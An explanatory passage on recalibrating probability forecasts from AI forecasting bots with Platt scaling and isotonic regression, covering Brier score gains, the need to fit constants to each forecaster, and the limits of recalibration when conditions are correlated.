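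Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016. The full method of Yuan and colleagues gained slightly less, 0.014, on different questions and used several extra forecasts for each one. If someone wants only a better-calibrated answer, recalibration is the obvious thing to try first.

The constants must suit the forecaster. Yuan and colleagues also tried Platt scaling with the constant *a* fixed at 1.73, a value from an earlier system whose forecasts were too close to 50%. This made GPT-5.1's Brier score 1.7% worse and raised total errors by 28%. Total errors rose because Platt scaling treats each forecast separately. For example, three exclusive outcomes at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.67, 0.19 and 0.02, which add up to 0.88.

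Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that fits any rising curve, often worked with as few as 50 past answers. But corrections fitted to one model or set of problems transferred unevenly to others. A forecaster who changes the model, the subject or the way of splitting questions may need to refit the correction on new results.

Recalibration also can't recover relations between the parts that a formula ignored. Suppose each of many bills needs four conditions to hold, each with probability 0.90. For half of the bills, the conditions all fail together, and for the other half, no two ever do. Multiplication gives every bill a 0.66 chance of passing, although 90% of the first half and 60% of the second will pass. Platt scaling can raise all the forecasts to 0.75, which is calibrated, but telling the two kinds of bill apart requires asking what could make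 the conditions fail.
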